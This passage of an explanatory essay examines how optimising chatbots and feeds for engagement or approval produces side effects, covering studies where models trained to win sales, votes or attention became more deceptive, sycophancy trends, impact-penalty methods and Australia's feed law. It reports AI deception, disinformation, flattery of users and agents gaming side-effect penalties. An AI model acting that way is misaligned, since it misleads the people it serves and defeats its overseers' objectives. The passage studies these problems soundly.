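The decline in accuracy matters more as models become more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. Earlier systems had been no more persuasive than people on average.

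### Competing for an audience

Sellers, candidates and influencers who use language models will want the model that wins them the most customers, votes or attention. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to succeed in simulations of these three contests and measured what else changed.

| Contest | Gain | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
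| Elections | 4.9% higher vote share | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%; promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

The models became more deceptive despite instructions to stay truthful. All the percentages are relative, so the most striking one means that disinformation nearly tripled. That could be a rise from 1 to 2.9 percent of posts or from 20 to 58 percent, depending on how common it was at the start.

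The models were built for the study, and no real customers or voters took part. As with persuasion, the deception may have won the audience over, or it may only have accompanied livelier writing. El and Zou could find out which by removing the false statements from the winning messages and rerunning the contests.

In an election, vote shares add up to 100 percent, so if every candidate adopted such a model, their advantages would largely cancel out, while the additional disinformation would remain. If the disinformation was what won votes, no candidate could safely give it up alone. Creators who rely on clickbait to outrank their rivals face the same problem, but language models can write and test far more messages.

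### Have newer models become less sycophantic?

Some forms of sycophancy have nearly disappeared. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated tests behind 50 well-known claims on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. It counted a claim as expired if the effect had shrunk to a fifth of its original size or less by the end of that period. Six of the eleven claims about sycophancy and deception had expired. For example, current models rarely abandon a correct answer just because a user challenges it.

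Models had become better at sticking to correct answers, but their tendency to praise work more when the user says they like it had become stronger. A more knowledgeable model may stick to correct answers simply because it is surer of them, so the improvement doesn't show that training on approval has become harmless. Knowledge helps less when someone shares a poem and hopes to hear that it's good, because there is no correct answer to defend.

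Sycophancy has not fallen steadily across model generations. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored three generations of Google's Gemini models and found an average sycophancy of 1.43 for version 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0, where higher is worse. The increase from 2.0 to 2.5 was small but statistically significant, while 2.0 and 3.0 did not differ significantly.

Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in real conversations where people asked its chatbot, Claude, for personal guidance. The classifier found it in 9 percent of all these conversations, 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality, according to results quoted by Willison (2026). The rate for relationships is the most worrying because Cheng's experiments concerned the same kind of advice. But the classifier checked whether Claude would push back and give honest praise,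 while Cheng's team counted approval of users' actions, so comparing their figures doesn't show whether the problem has shrunk.

Stored information about a user can also make a chatbot more sycophantic. Calacci (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of context from 38 people. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a stored profile of the user raised its tendency to agree too readily by 45 percent. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested assistants that can save a user's false claim and read it again in a later chat.

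| Models | Later failures, claim not saved | Later failures, claim saved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generations | 47.3% | 75.9% | 28.6 points |
| Latest generation | 16.8% | 40.8% | 24.0 points |

The latest models fail much less often in both cases, but saving the false claim adds almost as many failures as before. A test that starts with an empty memory would therefore miss more than half of their failures after a false claim has been saved. Memory can also hold the kind of personal detail by which Williams's models recognised susceptible users, so a company that trains on feedback from people with stored profiles would need to test its model with those profiles too.

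## Adding the missing outcome to the objective, or removing the objective

A company that dislikes what its feed or chatbot does to people can measure the harm and subtract it from the objective, or it can stop optimising for engagement or approval altogether. Either change also shows how closely the side effect is linked to the target. For example, if hostility falls a lot and engagement hardly changes, the hostility was incidental, but if engagement falls too, the hostility was probably contributing to engagement.

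### Putting a price on the side effect

With Y for the target and Z for the side effect, the penalised objective is

E[Y] − λE[Z]

where λ is the amount of engagement the company will give up to avoid one unit of the side effect. Suppose a feed can fill its top place with an angry post, which has a predicted engagement of 1.00 and a hostility of 0.5, or with a calm post, which has 0.95 and 0.1. The angry post scores 1.00 − 0.5λ and the calm one 0.95 − 0.1λ, so the calm post wins once λ exceeds 0.125. The company loses 5 percent of the engagement from that place and 80 percent of the hostility. If the calm post had an engagement of only 0.60, λ would have to exceed 1.

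Across a whole feed, the loss of engagement can be surprisingly small. In the bell-curve model, where hostility and predicted engagement are measured in standard deviations and have a correlation of ρ, setting λ equal to ρ makes the feed exactly as hostile as the pool it draws from. The feed's engagement advantage over the pool then falls to √(1 − ρ²) times its original size.

| Correlation (ρ) | Extra hostility without a penalty, top 1% shown | Engagement advantage lost by removing it |
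|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 sd | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.53 sd | 2% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 sd | 13% |
| 0.8 | 2.13 sd | 40% |

When the correlation is weak, the pool contains plenty of calm posts that are almost as engaging as the angry ones.

This calculation leaves out how users respond later. In the experiment that hid toxic posts, time on Facebook fell by 9 percent, although the extension did not try to replace those posts with equally engaging ones. If people who dislike the other party come back more often to argue, a calmer feed will also lose some of those visits. A company could test for this by randomly assigning users to several values of λ and following them for months. If the loss of engagement stayed close to what the ranking model predicted on the first day, the hostility was a by-product. If the loss kept growing, changing the users was probably helping the system reach its target, though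 some users might have become bored with the feed.

Meta's correction for housing ads is similar, but it limits the side effect instead of penalising it. It cut the ads' reach by about a tenth. The outside team that tested it got balanced audiences more cheaply by splitting the budget. An expensive correction therefore doesn't prove that the side effect and the target are hard to separate, because the correction itself may be poorly designed.

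### Measuring the outcome for every post

To use the penalised objective, a ranking system needs a value of Z for each of the thousands of posts it ranks. If Z is an attitude, no experiment can supply those values. Suppose 3,000 hostile posts, read over several months, raise a user's affective polarization by 0.03 sd. Each post contributes 0.00001 sd on average, and an experiment would need about 157 billion people per group to detect the effect of one post.

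Companies therefore have to penalise something they can measure in the post itself, such as hostility detected by a classifier. This proxy for Z can fail if less hostile posts don't improve attitudes, or if the classifier mislabels which posts are hostile.

Selection makes the classifier's mistakes matter more. Suppose its scores correlate at r with readers' judgements, and its errors are unrelated to engagement. If the company raises λ until the classifier rates the feed no more hostile than the pool, roughly 1 − r² of the original side effect remains. With r at 0.8 and ρ at 0.2, the feed is still 0.19 sd more hostile than the pool, down from 0.53, though the company measures no difference. The real errors are likely to be worse, because sarcasm is both engaging and hard for a classifier to detect, and people who post will learn which insults it misses.

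*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a game for testing whether AI systems avoid side effects. Wainwright and Eckersley insist that researchers use its side-effect measure only for testing, because a system trained on the measure would learn to do well on it without learning to avoid side effects in general. A platform can follow the same rule by penalising the classifier's score and judging the result with surveys that play no part in the ranking. OpenAI broke this rule with its sycophantic update by counting thumbs-up clicks in both training and the A/B test.

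### Penalising change in general

A penalty on Z only helps with side effects that somebody has thought of. Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to penalise large changes to the world in general, without a list. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most such proposals in the form

reward = task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)

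The baseline is the state the world would be in under some safe default, usually the system doing nothing, and d measures how far the actual state is from that baseline.

Relative reachability measures how many states the system can no longer reach. For example, a robot might be in a room with ten possible arrangements of chairs and a vase that is either whole or broken. At first it can reach all 20 combinations. After moving a chair it can still reach all 20, because it can move the chair back. After breaking the vase it can reach only 10, so the penalty is half of λ. The measure therefore penalises irreversible damage without the designer having to specify which objects to protect.

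Attainable utility preservation measures changes in how well the system could pursue other goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, define the reward for taking action a in state s as

R(s, a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here R is the task reward, ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ is the total reward the system could earn if it switched to goal i after this action. If the only other goal is to put flowers in the vase, worth 10 points, breaking the vase lowers Q from 10 to 0. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is one point, so a shortcut that breaks the vase is worth taking only if it earns at least one point more than the careful route.

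Turner and colleagues tested this in SafeLife, where patterns of cells on a grid grow and die depending on the state of their neighbours. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. Its task reward ignores the fragile green patterns scattered around the grid. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end differ from what they would have been had the agent done nothing. The agent with the penalty had one extra goal, to raise a number that a neural network used to summarise the screen, and nobody had chosen that goal to protect green cells.

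| Task | Points compared with an unpenalised agent | Side effects compared with an unpenalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Building, more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Building, with randomly spreading cells | 111% | 39% |
| Removing red cells | About equal | About 75% |

Turner and colleagues suspect that even such an arbitrary goal worked because destroying patterns makes many goals harder to reach, so almost any goal gives some protection. But the benefit varied a lot between tasks, and the researchers tested these agents in the same environments they had trained in. A cruder penalty on any change from the starting position protected green cells better in two of the four tasks, though its agent earned less reward. With randomly spreading cells, that agent usually earned none. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent with the more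 sophisticated penalty stopped moving.

Both measures concern what the *system* can still do, which fits a robot better than a feed. The penalty would apply if a feed narrowed someone's interests until it could get them to watch only partisan videos, because the feed would have lost the ability to pursue other goals. But a feed that made the person sad without changing what they clicked on might incur no penalty.

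### Choosing a baseline for a society

In SafeLife, researchers can copy the starting position and run it forward without the agent. Even there, Wainwright and Eckersley found a drawback in every baseline, and these drawbacks get worse when the environment is a society.

If the baseline is the starting state, changes the system did not cause also count as side effects. For a feed, the baseline would be public opinion on the day of launch, and the system would be penalised whenever a war or an election changed people's minds.

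A baseline in which the system never acted avoids this problem but can reward the system for undoing its own work. Lindner and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. In the baseline the vase breaks, so after earning the reward the robot can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. A health app that had helped someone stop smoking could likewise reduce its penalty by getting them to start again.

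Researchers can prevent this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, given the current state of the world. But the system then gets no credit for repairing damage. In another of their examples, a robot going shopping opens the front door, and if it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase. The robot receives the penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Similarly, a feed that had spread a false rumour would gain nothing by showing the correction, and might receive a second penalty for changing people's minds again.

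Doing nothing may not be safe either. If the system is driving a car, doing nothing means no one is steering. A feed that does nothing shows a blank page, which would be harmless on most days but not during a flood, when people need warnings.

Small actions can also have large and unpredictable consequences. Someone who sees a different post may go to a different party and marry a different person. Lindner and colleagues point out that almost everything a system does in such an environment looks like a big change, so a strong penalty stops it from acting and a weak one allows real damage. Penalising only changes in broad measures, such as average polarisation, would remove most of this noise, but somebody would have to list the measures that matter, and general penalties were supposed to replace that list. Path-specific objectives avoid some of these difficulties because they remove the reward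 for changing people instead of penalising every change.

A platform can estimate a social baseline by keeping a randomly chosen group of users on the old feed. The estimate is an average for the group, so it doesn't show how each user would have fared, and it misses any effect of the new feed on what producers make.

### Surveys and other signals

Many platforms rank posts by signals of whether users value them, as well as by predicted engagement. X subtracts points from a post's score when it predicts that the user will mark the post "not interested". A platform can also ask a small sample of users whether particular posts were worth their time, train a model to predict how other users would answer, and add that prediction to the score.

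In the example with X's weights, the insult scored 0.250 and the pensions explainer 0.173. If the user would call the explainer worthwhile with probability 0.6 and the insult with probability 0.3 (invented figures), the explainer ranks first once the survey term's weight is above 0.26.

Such surveys mainly correct proxy failures, because they measure what a post was worth to its reader. When researchers ranked tweets by stated preference, people kept the tweets that attacked their opponents. To reduce a side effect, a platform has to ask about it directly, and if it affects other people, the reader may be the wrong person to ask.

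In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) use a mathematical model to show how much value a feed can add without measuring value. On each visit, a user sees two items and picks one or neither. Everyone likes popular items moderately, with an average value of 1. Niche items are worth a great deal to a small share of users and −1 to everyone else, with an average value of zero. If one user in a hundred loves a niche item, it is worth 99 to that user.

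A user who dislikes the niche picks something on 84 percent of visits when both items are popular and on 76 percent when one is niche. Showing only popular items therefore maximises engagement if niche lovers are rare enough, but the platform never learns who they are. The platform can instead show one item of each kind at first, then return to popular items if the user's picks suggest that the niche doesn't appeal. The table gives the results when niche lovers are very rare. The horizon is roughly how many future visits the platform takes into account.

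| Horizon | Change in engagement | Change in value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 visit | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 10 visits | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 100 visits | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 1,000 visits | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The loss almost disappears because it occurs only while the platform is learning. The gain is large because engagement counts each visit at most once, however much the user enjoyed it. A user who loves niche items and already picked something on 84 percent of visits can add only 16 points to that figure, while the value of each visit multiplies.

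The gain is large mainly because of the assumption that a few people love the niche enormously. In simulations with less extreme tastes, and with a platform that didn't know in advance how tastes were distributed, Besbes and colleagues still found large gains in value for small losses of engagement in many cases. But they count only value to the user, so the model concerns a proxy failure. A feed that explored more widely would also find the few people who love a niche such as conspiracy videos.

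Burton and colleagues tested whether other rankings lead people to more accurate beliefs, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users*. First, 500 Americans, half of them liberal and half conservative, voted up, voted down or ignored 72 short posts arguing about six topics, which included religion, social media regulation and forecasts about society. A further 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on the same topics, read feeds of three posts and stated their beliefs again. The researchers chose the posts in one of five ways:

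- at random
- by total engagement of any kind
- by approval from the reader's own political side
- by approval from both sides ("bridging")
- by how much the posts were likely to improve the group's accuracy

People whose feeds favoured posts approved by their own side ended up with the most polarized and least accurate beliefs, yet rated the posts as more insightful. The bridging feed brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases. The feed chosen for accuracy led to more accurate judgements than the random feed or the engagement-based ones.

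This is evidence that a ranking can satisfy readers and mislead them at once, so adding a survey question about how insightful a post was could make matters worse. The evidence is weaker for real platforms, because participants read only a few posts and answered straight afterwards, and the university gives the direction of the effects but not their size. If the five groups were equal, each had about 200 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations between two groups without adjusting for people's first answers. Changes in attitude on real platforms have mostly been much smaller. A company that wanted to rank for accuracy would also need questions with known answers to learn from, and many political arguments have no known answer.

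The alternative rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced engagement only slightly overall, which is better evidence that such a change could be commercially viable on a real platform.

### Giving up the objective

A platform that goes back to a chronological feed doesn't need to measure any side effect of engagement ranking or decide how much weight to give it. The switch also removes side effects of the ranking that nobody has thought of, which a penalty on a named outcome can't do.

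When someone has already identified a side effect, removing the objective sacrifices more engagement than penalising the effect. In the bell-curve model with a correlation of 0.2, a penalty removes the extra hostility and loses 2 percent of the feed's advantage in engagement, while choosing posts at random removes the same hostility but loses the whole advantage. In Facebook's 2020 trial, the chronological feed reduced time spent by 20 percent and contained more untrustworthy sources.

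A chronological feed can be hostile too, because accounts that post more often take up more of it. This can happen without any company training a system to produce it. If a user follows 5 angry accounts that post 20 times a day and 45 calm ones that post twice a day, the angry accounts are a tenth of the accounts followed but supply 53 percent of the feed.

Removing the objective is also a less informative test than changing λ, because so much else changes with it. It may do little to help people who already use a ranked feed. In the trials on Facebook, Instagram and X, switching from the ranked to the chronological feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes. New users could benefit more, since they would choose whom to follow without the algorithm's suggestions, but nobody has tested that.

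### Australia's new law

In 2026 Australia considered making feeds without recommendations the default, but decided to let users choose, and published its plan on 8 September. The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026) said that platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose either personalised recommendations or the friends and creators they follow as their default.

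Rintoul reported in *Social media laws* that safety advocates and the Greens had wanted people to see recommendations only if they turned them on. Most experts also preferred that approach, Pearlman (2026) reported in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*. The default could make a large difference, because many people never change it. Before the experiment on X's algorithm, about three quarters of participants were using the ranked feed, although all of them could have used the chronological one.

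Parliament passed the law on 25 November, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the lower house (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*, 2026). The Greens supported it in return for higher fines, of up to 5 percent of a company's global revenue, and a right for users to sue. Platforms will have to offer an easy-to-find switch that turns off algorithmic feeds (Stan, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, 2026). The law takes effect after a year. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election.

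Much still depends on rules that the government hasn't finished. The Australian Government's September draft, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), let the minister decide which services must provide which controls. The communications department was still consulting on this in late November, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). GeekRadar also noted that a user's choice of feed determines which accounts supply the posts but not the order in which the posts appear. Unless the rules cover the order, a platform could fill the feed with followed accounts and still sort their posts by predicted replies.

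The law's wider duty to keep services safe may not cover political side effects either. Commenting on the draft, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) thought the duty was unlikely to extend to risks to democracy or elections, because the draft defined safety as protection from harmful content and conduct. The EU's Digital Services Act does cover such risks.

The law could still provide a good experiment. People who choose the followed-accounts feed will differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups would reveal little about the feed's effect. But if platforms sent the notification to randomly chosen users several months before the rest, researchers could compare everyone who had received it with everyone who hadn't. Suppose the notification led an extra 10 percent of people to switch, and switching changed some attitude by 0.1 sd. The average difference between the groups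 would be 0.01 sd, and detecting it would take about 157,000 survey responses from each group.
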